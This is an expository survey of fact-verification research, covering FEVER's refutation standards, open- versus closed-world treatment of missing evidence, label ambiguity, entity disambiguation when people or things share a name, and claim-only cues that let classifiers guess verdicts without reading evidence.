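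The Shakira ruling is also stricter than the general test. Most Colombian singers are not Canadian, so the sentence gives a reader stronger reason to disbelieve the claim than to believe it. Thorne and colleagues acknowledged that annotators could label the claim refuted on this basis, but advised them to look for more explicit evidence, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship. They wanted annotators to be cautious because their checks had found correct labels with insufficient evidence. The dataset therefore has two standards of proof. In general, a passage refutes a claim if it gives stronger reason to disbelieve the claim than to believe it, but for citizenship, jobs and film roles it must make the claim close to impossible.

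### Does the Kauai example pass?

Thorne and colleagues give the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" as a refutation of the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. The sentence doesn't mention Fiji, so it refutes the claim only if the reader adds the premise that a Hawaiian island is not in Fiji.

The Kauai example and the Shakira ruling are consistent about exclusivity, even though in both the evidence connects the subject with one place and the claim connects it with another. A person can be a citizen of two countries, so evidence of one citizenship doesn't refute a claim of another. But an island has only one location, and Hawaii and Fiji don't overlap, so evidence that Kauai is in one refutes a claim that it is in the other.

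They are not clearly consistent about outside knowledge. Annotators were to use common sense but not their own knowledge of the world, and part of the reason for the Shakira ruling was to keep such knowledge out. Yet nothing in the Kauai sentence separates Hawaii from Fiji. A reader who had never heard of either could take "Hawaiian" as the name of a group of islands within Fiji. The example is acceptable only if basic geography counts as common sense, and the guidelines don't define where common sense ends. (The Shakira ruling itself depends on knowing that countries permit dual citizenship, although there the organisers supplied the fact.)

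An annotator who applied the rule strictly could add a sentence that places Hawaii in the United States and another that describes Fiji as a separate country. The annotator would still have to rely on a little common sense, since neither sentence states that an American island cannot also be Fijian. Adding the sentences would also change the scoring, because a system that returned only the Kauai sentence would have just part of the evidence set and get no credit.

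### When the corpus is silent

Logicians and database designers distinguish two ways of treating a statement that is missing from a record. The open-world reading leaves it undecided, because the record may be incomplete. The closed-world reading treats it as false. A complete list of American presidents justifies the closed-world reading, since anyone missing from it was never president. A list of an actor's films in the opening paragraphs of a Wikipedia article doesn't justify it, because the list may include only some of the films.

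People switch between closed-world and open-world readings without noticing. ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs written to be difficult for language models, includes a passage about a film of *The Sound and the Fury* that names William Faulkner as the novel's author. It is paired with the statement that the rapper 2 Chainz wrote the novel, and the pair is labeled a contradiction. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) explains that the passage lists only Faulkner, so a reader concludes that nobody else was an author. Novels can have two authors, so a strict open-world reading would not rule out 2 Chainz as a co-author. The label is still sensible, because a writer who names one author normally means that there was only one.

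FEVER's label "not enough information" follows the open-world reading. If no sentence in Wikipedia supports or excludes a claim, the claim gets this label even if it is false. The label was meant for claims that another public source might settle. Annotators had a separate option for claims that no public information could settle because they were ambiguous, vague, personal or implausible. Thorne and colleagues excluded 6.63% of the claims, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", as too vague or ambiguous. Annotators also had instructions to flag claims with words such as "many", "rarely" or "famous".

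Someone checking facts in practice may want the closed-world reading, which treats a claim as false when no trusted evidence supports it. Professional fact-checkers sometimes refute claims on this basis, but FEVER's rules don't allow a system to do so.

Recent systems include the open-world rule in a language model's instructions. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write more than a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then had another model check claims from a sample of them against Wikipedia and a list of vetted websites. Their prompt lets the model judge a claim supported, refuted or insufficient. It includes the rule "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence" and reserves "refuted" for evidence that contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. In the prompt's examples, evidence that a school opened in 1850 refutes a claim that it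 opened in 1920, while evidence that only places the school in Paris is insufficient.

Saeed and Razniewski used a program to search the model's explanation of each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention", and to change the verdict to "insufficient" if it found one. This affected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts, so the model occasionally treated silence as refutation despite an explicit rule and worked examples in the prompt.

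In articles by GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. A closed-world reading, which counts claims with insufficient evidence as false, would raise the share of false claims from about 1% to about 32%.

People also find it hard to tell refutation from insufficient evidence. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the model's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 31 of the "insufficient" verdicts, 29 of the "supported" ones and 27 of the "refuted" ones. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the lower agreement on refutation to cases where it was unclear whether the evidence contradicted the claim or only failed to mention it.

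### Teaching a classifier to recognise silence

A classifier has to learn the open-world rule from examples. Thorne and colleagues created two kinds for claims labelled "not enough information." One pairs the claim with a sentence from the page closest to it. For "Shakira is Canadian," that sentence might describe her as Colombian, so the classifier sees a related fact that doesn't settle the claim, which is the situation the ruling is about. The other pairs the claim with a random sentence, such as one about a Norwegian bridge, and the classifier learns only to notice a change of subject.

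Training on nearest-page examples instead of random ones raised the complete system's FEVER score by about nine points, but raised the share of correct verdicts by less than two points, from 50.37% to 52.09%. Most of the difference comes from the scoring rules, which give credit without evidence only for claims labelled "not enough information". The classifier trained on random sentences missed many of these claims. It made up for them with correct verdicts on other claims, but those often lacked the evidence required for credit.

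A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies and the similarity between claim and evidence scored 19.04% with nearest-page examples and 19.42% with random ones. The quality of the invented examples mattered only for a model that compared claim and evidence in more detail.

Language models no longer need such training, but the one that Pavlíček and colleagues tested against all of Wikipedia had the same weakness.

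### Do the passage and the claim describe the same event?

A passage that seems to refute a claim about an event may describe a different event. Researchers on textual entailment had met this problem before FEVER. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with two sentences, one about a boat that sank in the Pacific and the other about a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but both can be true if they are about different boats.

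Neither always nor never assuming that two sentences describe the same event works as a general rule. Annotators who never assume it will find contradictions only between broad statements. Always assuming it produces absurd contradictions. Bowman and colleagues point out that "I had a sandwich for lunch today" would then contradict a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court, because no single event could be both.

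They solved this by tying each pair of sentences to a photograph. Workers read a caption without seeing the picture and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field," a definitely false caption is that the pets are sitting on a couch. Other dogs may be sitting on couches, but they aren't in this photo. The method produced SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs. With the scene fixed, annotators agreed most about contradictions, with a kappa of 0.77, and least about neutral pairs, with 0.60.

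A later dataset, MultiNLI, extended the task to other kinds of text, including government documents, where no photograph shows what is being described. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports that its creators expected disagreement about which sentences described the same thing, but were surprised to find that this wasn't a major issue. People who see two sentences side by side apparently tend to make the same assumptions about whether the sentences describe the same thing.

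Earlier guidelines had spelled out some of those assumptions. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) argued that a contradiction detector must determine whether two texts concern the same event. Under the guidelines in de Marneffe's longer version of the paper, annotators were to assume that matching descriptions, such as "a woman" in both texts, referred to the same person unless there was clear evidence otherwise. For events, they were to use their judgement. A report of a ferry collision that killed at least 28 people and a report of a ferry sinking that killed 100 or more counted as contradictory. Reports of a suicide bombing in Mosul and a car bombing south of Baghdad did not, because they probably described separate attacks.

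The ferry example also shows how loose De Marneffe's standard was. "At least 28" and "100 or more" are compatible as numbers, even for a single ferry. De Marneffe counted two texts as contradictory if they were very unlikely to be true together. This resembles FEVER's general test but differs from its ruling that five awards include three.

FEVER's verdict is a judgement of entailment, so it also requires the evidence and the claim to describe the same event. In SNLI, both sentences describe the same photograph, but FEVER's evidence sentences come from a search engine and may describe something other than what the claim describes. This causes little trouble for most FEVER claims, because they name their subject and state a simple fact about it. Glockner and colleagues observe that once a system has resolved the names, the evidence is enough to refute the claim.

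Names may not be enough to show that a passage and a claim are about the same event. Glockner and colleagues cite a false claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest in question was about gas extraction. A report on the gas protest refutes the claim only if both are about the same protest. Comparing the texts cannot rule out that there were two protests.

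Thorne and colleagues tested an entailment classifier trained only on SNLI. Given FEVER's annotated evidence, it chose the right verdict for 38.54% of claims, slightly above chance and less than half the score of the same type of classifier trained on FEVER. SNLI's captions differ from encyclopedia sentences in many ways, so the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene may account for only part of the gap.

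### How often are the labels themselves in doubt?

If refutation depends on unstated premises, careful annotators will sometimes disagree about whether to accept them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han et al., 2025) measured this disagreement in 1,749 examples from 14 verification benchmarks, including HoVer and SciFact but not FEVER. Each example pairs a document with a statement and is labeled by whether the document supports the statement.

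Four language models checked every example. When at least one disagreed with the label, three more language-model judges assessed its reasoning. All three approved the reasoning in 344 examples, and two researchers then read each of these. They classed 159 as ambiguous (9.1% of all examples) and 117 as mislabelled (6.7%). In the other 68, the label was right and the model was wrong. The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 examples.

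Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by the main cause of the doubt:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or indirect, for instance giving only part of a person's name. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The verdict depends on a fact outside the document, such as "Red Devils" being a name for Manchester United. |
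| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on rounding, such as 1,000 for 1,000.3. |
| Other | 2.5% | |

The knowledge category covers the Kauai problem as it appears in other benchmarks. Readers who know the relevant fact reach a different verdict from readers who don't, even though both have followed the instructions.

The share of ambiguous examples varied by dataset. HoVer, which is built much like FEVER, had 19 out of 300, SciFact had one out of 90, and ExpertQA, which covers answers to experts' questions, had 14 out of 100. These shares can't be applied to the full benchmarks. Before the count, a language model had removed about 42% of the collected examples because their statements seemed ambiguous or unverifiable when read alone. Nobody read the examples on which all the models agreed with the label, so some errors probably remain.

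Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the nine models that Seo and colleagues compared. These were the top five at the start, scored by macro F1, which averages performance on the two labels:

| Model | Original examples | Cleaned examples | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
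| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for verification, went from slightly ahead of o1 to four points behind it. Its drop below the R1-Llama model means less, since only half a point separates them. The method may also have favoured the general-purpose models. It flagged examples only when a large language model disagreed with the label, so it was more likely to remove or correct examples that similar models got wrong. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking for this reason, but other models may make similar errors. The same selection helps explain the very low scores on the ambiguous examples, since at least one screening model had disagreed with each original label.

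The audit provides little information about refutation in particular. Some of the 14 benchmarks distinguish statements that a document contradicts from statements it doesn't support, but Seo and colleagues merged the two into "not attributable". Two annotators would therefore count as agreeing even if one labelled "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted and the other labelled it "not enough information".

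## How does the system know which person or thing a claim is about?

A passage can refute a claim only if both are about the same thing, but a name can often refer to more than one thing. Thorne and colleagues give the example "David Beckham was with United." The claim doesn't specify a football club, and Wikipedia has many entities called United, including United Airlines. An annotator would still readily accept a sentence about Beckham playing for Manchester United as support.

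FEVER's annotators could identify the names in a claim more easily because they knew which page it came from. The dataset records that page, but Thorne and colleagues argue that systems should use it only in training and development. At test time, a system has to work out what "United" means from the claim, for instance by finding Beckham's page first.

Thorne and colleagues excluded 6.63% of claims from the test as too vague or ambiguous. But annotators who knew the source page would have had little reason to flag a claim like the one about Beckham, which is ambiguous only to someone who doesn't know which page it came from.

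Many other claims make clear what they are about. Glockner and colleagues cite a FEVER claim that "Poseidon" grossed $181,674,817 worldwide on a budget of $160 million. Because it gives a budget and box-office takings, the claim must be about a film rather than the Greek god. They consider FEVER's claims typically clear enough in this respect, but add that working out what the names refer to does not reveal the claimant's source.

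### Titles, linkers and retrievers

The simplest way to resolve a name is to look for a page with that title. Wikipedia keeps its titles unique by adding a qualifier in brackets where necessary, as in "Savages (band)". About 10% of the pages in FEVER's corpus have one. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018) describes how the system that won the 2018 competition handled these pages. Title matching yields about eight pages per claim, and the system keeps all those without a qualifier. For the others, a neural network compares the claim with the page's title and first sentence, and the system keeps the best matches.

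Nie and colleagues also tried ranking these pages by how many people visit them. The table gives the share of claims for which the top five pages contained a complete set of evidence:

| Ranking of the matched pages | All claims that need evidence | Claims with evidence on a page with a bracketed title |
|---|---|---|
| Title matching alone | 83.30% | 60.15% |
| Page views | 87.98% | 85.61% |
| Neural network | 88.51% | 87.93% |
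| Page views and neural network | 88.63% | 88.72% |

Choosing the Wikipedia page with the most views identifies the right person or thing almost as well as using a neural network that processes the claim. FEVER took its claims from popular pages, so the most popular person or thing with a given name is usually the right one. In the full system, adding the network to page views raised the score on the competition's test set from 64.21% to 64.23%. FEVER is therefore a poor test of whether a system can distinguish between people or things that share a name.

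Another method, entity linking, is a separate task that matches each name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikidata. If several entries share the name, the linker has to choose between them, which is called entity disambiguation. Linkers typically weigh how often the name refers to each entry in general against how well each entry fits the surrounding words.

The first FEVER system had no step for identifying the person or thing a claim was about. Its retriever picked the pages that best matched the claim, so the claim was in effect about whatever those pages were about.

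### AmbER sets

Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, tested how well retrievers distinguish between entities that share a name. For example, Abe Lincoln is the name of both the American president and a musician. A retriever that finds the president's page for a query about the president may just be returning the most famous Lincoln. It must also find the musician's page for a query about the musician to show that it can tell the two apart.

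Chen and colleagues therefore grouped queries into AmbER sets (short for Ambiguous Entity Retrieval), which meet three criteria:

- All the queries in a set are about entities that share a name.
- The set covers both the most popular bearer of the name, called the head entity, and less popular ones, called tail entities.
- Each query contains enough information to identify its subject. "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" fails this test because it applies to every Abe Lincoln.

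They generated the sets automatically from Wikidata. They first collected names that several entities share, including nicknames, and used Wikipedia page views from October 2019 to find the most popular entity, called the head entity. They dropped the set if the head entity's lead over the next most popular entity was less than 10%. They then took facts about each entity from a fixed list of properties, such as the instrument a person plays or the author of a book. They discarded any property that two entities in the set had in common, and any fact that did not appear near the start of the entity's Wikipedia page.

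Templates turned each remaining fact into a true claim, a false claim and questions for other tests. This produced 11,884 claims in 2,093 sets about people, and 27,608 claims in 5,237 sets about other things, such as films, songs and businesses.

Four retrievers then searched Wikipedia with the claims: TF-IDF, a dense retriever called DPR, and two based on entity linkers, BLINK and Bootleg. The table shows how often the right page came first:

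| Retriever | People, head | People, tail | Other things, head | Other things, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.5% | 8.2% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| DPR | 23.9% | 13.3% | 48.0% | 24.8% |
| BLINK | 64.4% | 49.0% | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| Bootleg | 43.0% | 28.2% | 4.6% | 2.4% |

Every retriever did better on head entities. The highest share of sets in which a retriever found the right page for every claim was 5.6%, by BLINK on people. This measure is strict because a set about people has nearly six claims on average. BLINK was right on 55.9% of claims about people, and at that rate six independent attempts would all succeed only 3% of the time.

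Not all of these errors were confusions between namesakes. Among people, BLINK ranked a namesake's page above the right one for 9.8% of claims about head entities and 32.2% of claims about tail entities. TF-IDF did so for 19.5% and 67.5%. DPR did so for only 10.0% of the claims about tail entities, but it put the right page first for just 13.3% of them, and its top result was usually about neither the right person nor a namesake.

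Chen and colleagues also measured the effect on verdicts, using a classifier trained on FEVER. For claims about people, its verdicts were correct 77.7% of the time when it was given the right page and 59.8% when it was given BLINK's top 20 pages. Half the claims are true, so giving the same answer every time would score 50%. With the right page, the classifier did better on tail entities (80.3%) than on head entities (73.6%), which indicates that the bias towards popular entities comes from retrieval.

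Some of the errors the classifier made when it had the right page may be due to the labels. AmbER labels the claim that Abe Lincoln the musician played the piano as false because Wikidata lists the trombone. Under FEVER's rulings on jobs and film roles, neither that claim nor most of the claims about film casts that AmbER labels false would count as refuted. Film casts and screenwriters supply 45% of the facts in the AmbER sets about things other than people, where the classifier was right only 66.6% of the time with the right page.

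People have little trouble with these names. Chen and colleagues gave seven participants about 120 of the questions, each with three pages about entities that share the name. The participants picked the right page every time when the name referred to a person and 97.9% of the time when it referred to something else. The best retriever scored 79.6% and 74.1% on the same choices.

### Rare names and shared names

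Tail entities could be difficult to identify because they are obscure or because they share a name with something better known. In *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, Provatorova, Bhargav and colleagues (2021) used a dataset called ShadowLink to separate these two explanations. It contains short web page excerpts that mention the most popular person or thing with a given name, a less popular one with the same name, or something obscure that typically doesn't share its name.

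GENRE, one of eight entity linkers in the study, scored 0.93 out of 1 on the obscure things, so obscurity alone was not much of a problem for it. It scored 0.42 on the most popular bearers of a shared name and 0.26 on the less popular ones, where the best linker, AIDA, scored 0.35. Two human annotators averaged about 0.95 on both popular and less popular bearers, after the researchers excluded the 15% of excerpts that at least one annotator found ambiguous.

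The linkers often ignored the context. Provatorova and colleagues also put each name into sentences that gave no clue to its meaning, to find each linker's default choice. The linker REL wrongly made its default choice for 50.9% of the excerpts about less popular bearers of a name.

### When the identifying detail is the false one

Making a claim false can also remove a clue about which person it refers to. Chen and colleagues made false claims by replacing the true value with the most popular wrong one. The piano is the most common instrument in Wikidata, so "Abe Lincoln played the trombone" became "Abe Lincoln played the piano," which removed the best clue that the claim was about the musician.

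Some invented numbers show how this can change a linker's choice. Suppose that 99 out of 100 mentions of "Abe Lincoln" mean the president, and that "trombone" is 500 times as likely to appear in a sentence about the musician as in one about the president. The odds in favour of the musician are

(1 / 99) × 500 ≈ 5 to 1

so the linker chooses the musician. If "piano" is only 50 times as likely, the odds fall to about 1 to 2, and the linker chooses the president. The system then looks for evidence on the wrong page and will probably find nothing about a piano.

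The claim still mentions playing an instrument, which points to a musician. Similarly, a false box-office figure in the "Poseidon" claim wouldn't mislead the system, because a figure of any size implies a film. But if two films had the same title, the figure might be the only clue to which one was meant, and a wrong figure could lead the system to the wrong film.

The opposite error is also possible. If someone writes "Abe Lincoln played the trombone" about the president, a system that looks for the Lincoln who best fits the claim will find the musician of that name and return "supported". Choosing among people with the same name by how well they fit a claim favours those for whom it is true, so a false claim about one person can pass as a true claim about another.

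Checking whether the chosen entities make sense together could make this worse. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) describes a system that replaces every name in a text with its chosen entity, has a language model judge whether the result is coherent, and chooses again if it isn't. This makes sense for ordinary text, but false claims often put unrelated things together, as Dong and colleagues found in FEVER, so the right reading of a false claim may look incoherent.

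The AmbER results don't measure how often false details mislead retrievers, because they combine true and false claims. Comparing claims with questions, which contain no false details, doesn't settle it either, because some retrievers do better on questions and others on claims. In the tests about people, Bootleg found the right page for 67.2% of questions and 34.8% of claims, while BLINK found it for 31.7% of questions and 55.9% of claims.

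### One biography, two people

Shared names also cause errors when a program checks text written by a language model. A common method, FActScore, splits the text into short claims, checks each one against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. It treats a text as accurate if all its claims are true, but Chiang and Lee found in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) that a text can be wrong even when every claim has support.

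In one example, Llama-2-13b-chat, an older open model, wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. Wikipedia has pages for a swimmer called Dick Hanley, born in 1936, and an American football figure of the same name, who died in 1970. Each claim matches one of the two pages, so the biography scores 100%, although it describes a man who never existed.

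Chiang and Lee proposed a stricter score, D-FActScore. It first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the whole group and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. If a text says that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, pages about two different Dick Hanleys can no longer support one claim each.

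They tested the two scores on 500 names that several people in Wikipedia share. Each model received five retrieved passages, often about more than one bearer of the name, and wrote a biography from them. Human annotators scored 100 biographies per model:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

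Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on the stricter D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which helps with individual claims, but worse at telling different people apart. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but missed some of the confusion between people, giving Llama 86.4%.

A person's popularity had little influence on whom these models wrote about. When a biography covered just one of several people in the retrieved passages, that person was the most popular of them only 45% to 55% of the time.

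Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) found similar mistakes in question answering. In *AmbigDocs*, they gave language models documents about several people or things with the same name. The models often merged facts about them or didn't make clear which one an answer was about.

### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

Another remedy is to make each claim self-contained by rewriting it so that it identifies its subject and a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. "He died in 1970" might become "Dick Hanley died in 1970," which Wikipedia supports. But if the biography containing the claim introduces him as a swimmer, the rewritten claim should be "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970," which Wikipedia doesn't support.

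*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) considers how much identifying detail to add to a claim. One example is the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. In the source text, Ann Jansson is a Swedish footballer, so the name alone isn't enough to identify her. Adding "the Swedish footballer" helps. Her birth date and club would identify her even better, but a document would then have to confirm those details too, and most documents about her don't mention her birth date.

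They turn this into a rule. Let M be the set of rewritten claims that all identify the subject, and E(m) the set of documents that fully support a version m. The best version is

the m in M for which E(m) has the most documents.

In practice, prompting GPT-4 Turbo in two steps approximates the rule. The first step is to ask the model whether it can identify several people or things with the name and, if so, what kind of detail would tell them apart, such as a profession or birth year. The second is to ask it to add that detail from the original text.

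Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. They counted a result as right only if the verdict matched the human label and was based on the page about the right person.

| Form of the claim | Supported claims right | Unsupported claims right | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple rewriting | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
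| SAFE, an existing method | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Rewriting helped, but even the best method misjudged more than 60% of unsupported claims. Some of these may be ordinary errors of judgement, unrelated to names. Most claims in the sample were supported, so overall accuracy rose only from 68.7% to between 73.4% and 76.2%. Simple rewriting had the highest overall accuracy.

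Adding too much detail to a claim also causes errors. If "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area* was released in 2018," a source that gives the date but doesn't call the album a compilation no longer supports the claim, and the checker marks the date as unsupported. In a separate experiment with invented evidence, Gunjal and Durrett found that unnecessary details caused this kind of error in 1.7% of claims with SAFE and 9.6% with simple rewriting. A biography can contain dozens of claims, so even the lower rate could produce an error in many biographies.

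Rewriting also depends on what the original text contains. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) instructs a language model to complete a partial name only if the question or surrounding text gives the full one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model answer "Cannot be decontextualized". *TriQua* (2026) counts a claim with an unclear reference as self-contained if the source text is equally vague. These rules keep the model from inventing an identity for the subject, but they leave some claims ambiguous.

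### How far has the gap closed?

Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, tested newer language models on ShadowLink. In their system, a retriever proposes 16 candidates for each name, and a language model picks one or answers that none of them fits. These are the scores for GPT-5.4-mini, out of 100:

| Source of the candidates | Less popular bearers | Most popular bearers |
|---|---|---|
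| Wikipedia's own search | 59.7 | 79.6 |
| BM25 | 74.8 | 86.8 |
| Trained dense retriever | 83.8 | 84.8 |

In 2021, AIDA scored 35 on less popular bearers of a shared name and 56 on the most popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The gap is one point with a trained retriever and a newer language model. With Wikipedia's own search, both scores are much higher than AIDA's, but the gap is still about 20 points.

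The one-point gap understates the language model's remaining bias toward popular bearers of a name, because the trained retriever found the right answer more often for less popular ones. Its candidates included the right answer for 95.4% of the less popular bearers and 89.6% of the most popular. Dividing the scores by these shares suggests that, when the right answer was among the candidates, the model chose it roughly 88% of the time for less popular bearers and 95% of the time for the most popular.

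Polat and colleagues saw the same preference in sports news. In several cases, "England" meant the national football team, but the model chose the country, even though the team was among the candidates and the text clearly described a match.

Letting the model choose none of the candidates helps only partly. Across nine test sets, BM25 failed to supply the right candidate for 9.6% of names. On average, GPT-5.4-mini correctly chose none in 45.3% of these cases and chose a wrong candidate in the rest. In fact verification, each such mistake leads the system to evidence about the wrong person or thing.

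ShadowLink is also easier than FEVER in one respect. Its excerpts are ordinary sentences from the web, about three times as long as a FEVER claim, and nobody has altered them to make them false. So the fact that the gap has nearly disappeared doesn't show that newer systems can identify the subject of a claim when the identifying detail is wrong.

Newer search methods can also bring the bias back. Some systems have a language model add likely answers or keywords to a query before the search. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) tested whether this mainly helps to find documents about the most popular meaning of an ambiguous query. One method avoided this bias when used with BM25, possibly because it rewords the query instead of guessing an answer. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that retrievers are systematically weak on rare entities, so adding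 a search does not by itself fill the gaps in a language model's knowledge.

Those gaps are large for people who aren't famous. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested 36 language models' knowledge of named people and things, with the role, affiliation and field supplied to make clear who was meant. The models did no better on 80 contributors to the GPT-5 technical report than on invented names. This matters for rewriting methods like Gunjal and Durrett's, because a model with no information about the less famous of two people who share a name can't identify the name as ambiguous.

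Outside Wikipedia, a checker may first have to work out which documents are about the same person. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) gave two Claude models 372 borderline pairs of researchers' names with the same surname and first initial, along with paper titles, journals and shared co-authors. The models could answer "same", "different" or "unsure", and they agreed on 42% of the pairs. Both confidently answered "same" for Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, apparently because the two had co-authors in common, although their given names are clearly different.

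Some current fact-checking systems rely on the language model that gives the verdict to check that the evidence is about the right person or thing. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs the model to match the entity first and, when it combines passages, to check that a shared name refers to the same person or thing in each. It also forbids the model from using memory to fill gaps, so the model can tell two namesakes apart only if the passages contain details that distinguish them.

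## Do systems read the evidence or guess from the claim?

A system can return the right verdict without using any evidence. It may infer the label from the claim's wording, or the language model that chooses the verdict may have learned the answer in training. The FEVER score only partly guards against this, because a system could retrieve the annotated sentences and then guess the verdict from the claim.

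### Claims that give away their labels

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to label FEVER claims from the text of the claim alone. It labelled 61.7% of the development set correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. With retrieved evidence, the first FEVER system labels 52.1% of the same claims correctly and the winner of the 2018 competition labels 69.7%, only eight points more than BERT without evidence.

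To find out what BERT was relying on, they ranked every pair of adjacent words w by how well it predicted a label l:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

The logarithm is large if claims containing w have the label l much more often than claims in general. Multiplying by p(w, l), the frequency of the pair and label together, keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. Most of the top ten phrases for "refuted" were negative:

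| Phrase in the claim | Share labelled refuted, training set | Share labelled refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |
| incapable (of) being | 89% | 96% |

Only about 20% of all training claims are refuted, and a third of those in the development set.

These cues come from the way annotators altered claims. They negated true claims to make false ones, but no matching step produced true negative claims, such as "Kauai is not in Fiji," so negative wording became a sign of a false claim. The interface discouraged annotators from just inserting "not", which may be why so many claims contain "failed to" or "incapable of".

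The cues for the other labels are weaker. Of the claims containing "at least", 72% were labelled "supported" in the training set but only 48% in the development set. Schuster and colleagues estimate that such phrases could reveal the label of about 34% of refuted claims, 33% of supported ones and 16% of those labelled "not enough information".

BERT's training text included Wikipedia, so BERT might also have memorized some of the facts. To separate the effect of memorization from that of wording, Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of classifier twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text, which carry some knowledge of the world, and 54.1% with random ones, so wording accounts for most of its success.

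A claim's wording helps systems most when the only choices are supported and refuted. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got 79.09% of these verdicts right from the claim alone and 92.24% with evidence. The 2020 paper attributes the high claim-only score to FEVER's artificial claims and describes the problem as worse than in datasets of naturally occurring claims.

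### The symmetric test set

A high score without evidence doesn't prove that a system ignores evidence when it has some. To test that, Schuster and colleagues built a set of claims and passages in which the claim's wording is useless. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER, then wrote a new claim and a new passage that state a contrary fact. Combining the two claims with the two passages gives four pairs:

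| Claim | Real passage: Tim Roth is an English actor | Invented passage: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Supported | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim appears once with each label, so a classifier that sees only the claim gets exactly half of the pairs right. The full set has 956 pairs, made from 239 originals. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases. (The Tim Roth example is nevertheless at odds with FEVER's ruling on Shakira, under which evidence of one nationality doesn't refute a claim of another.)

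Three classifiers trained on FEVER did much worse on this set than on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims:

| Classifier | FEVER | Symmetric set | FEVER, reweighted training | Symmetric set, reweighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN, from the 2018 winner | 81.8% | 58.7% | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 84.6% | 61.6% |

NSMN had labelled all the original pairs correctly, so its 23-point drop can't be due to unusually hard originals. But wording may not explain the whole drop. The invented passages contradict real-world facts, and a model that has learned that Tim Roth is English may get them wrong for that reason.

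The last two columns show an attempt to fix this. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight in training to claims that break the pattern, such as true claims containing "did not". After reweighting, "did not" coincided with the label "refuted" only 35% of the time. The reweighting raised accuracy on the symmetric set by about three points and lowered it on FEVER, where the cues still help.

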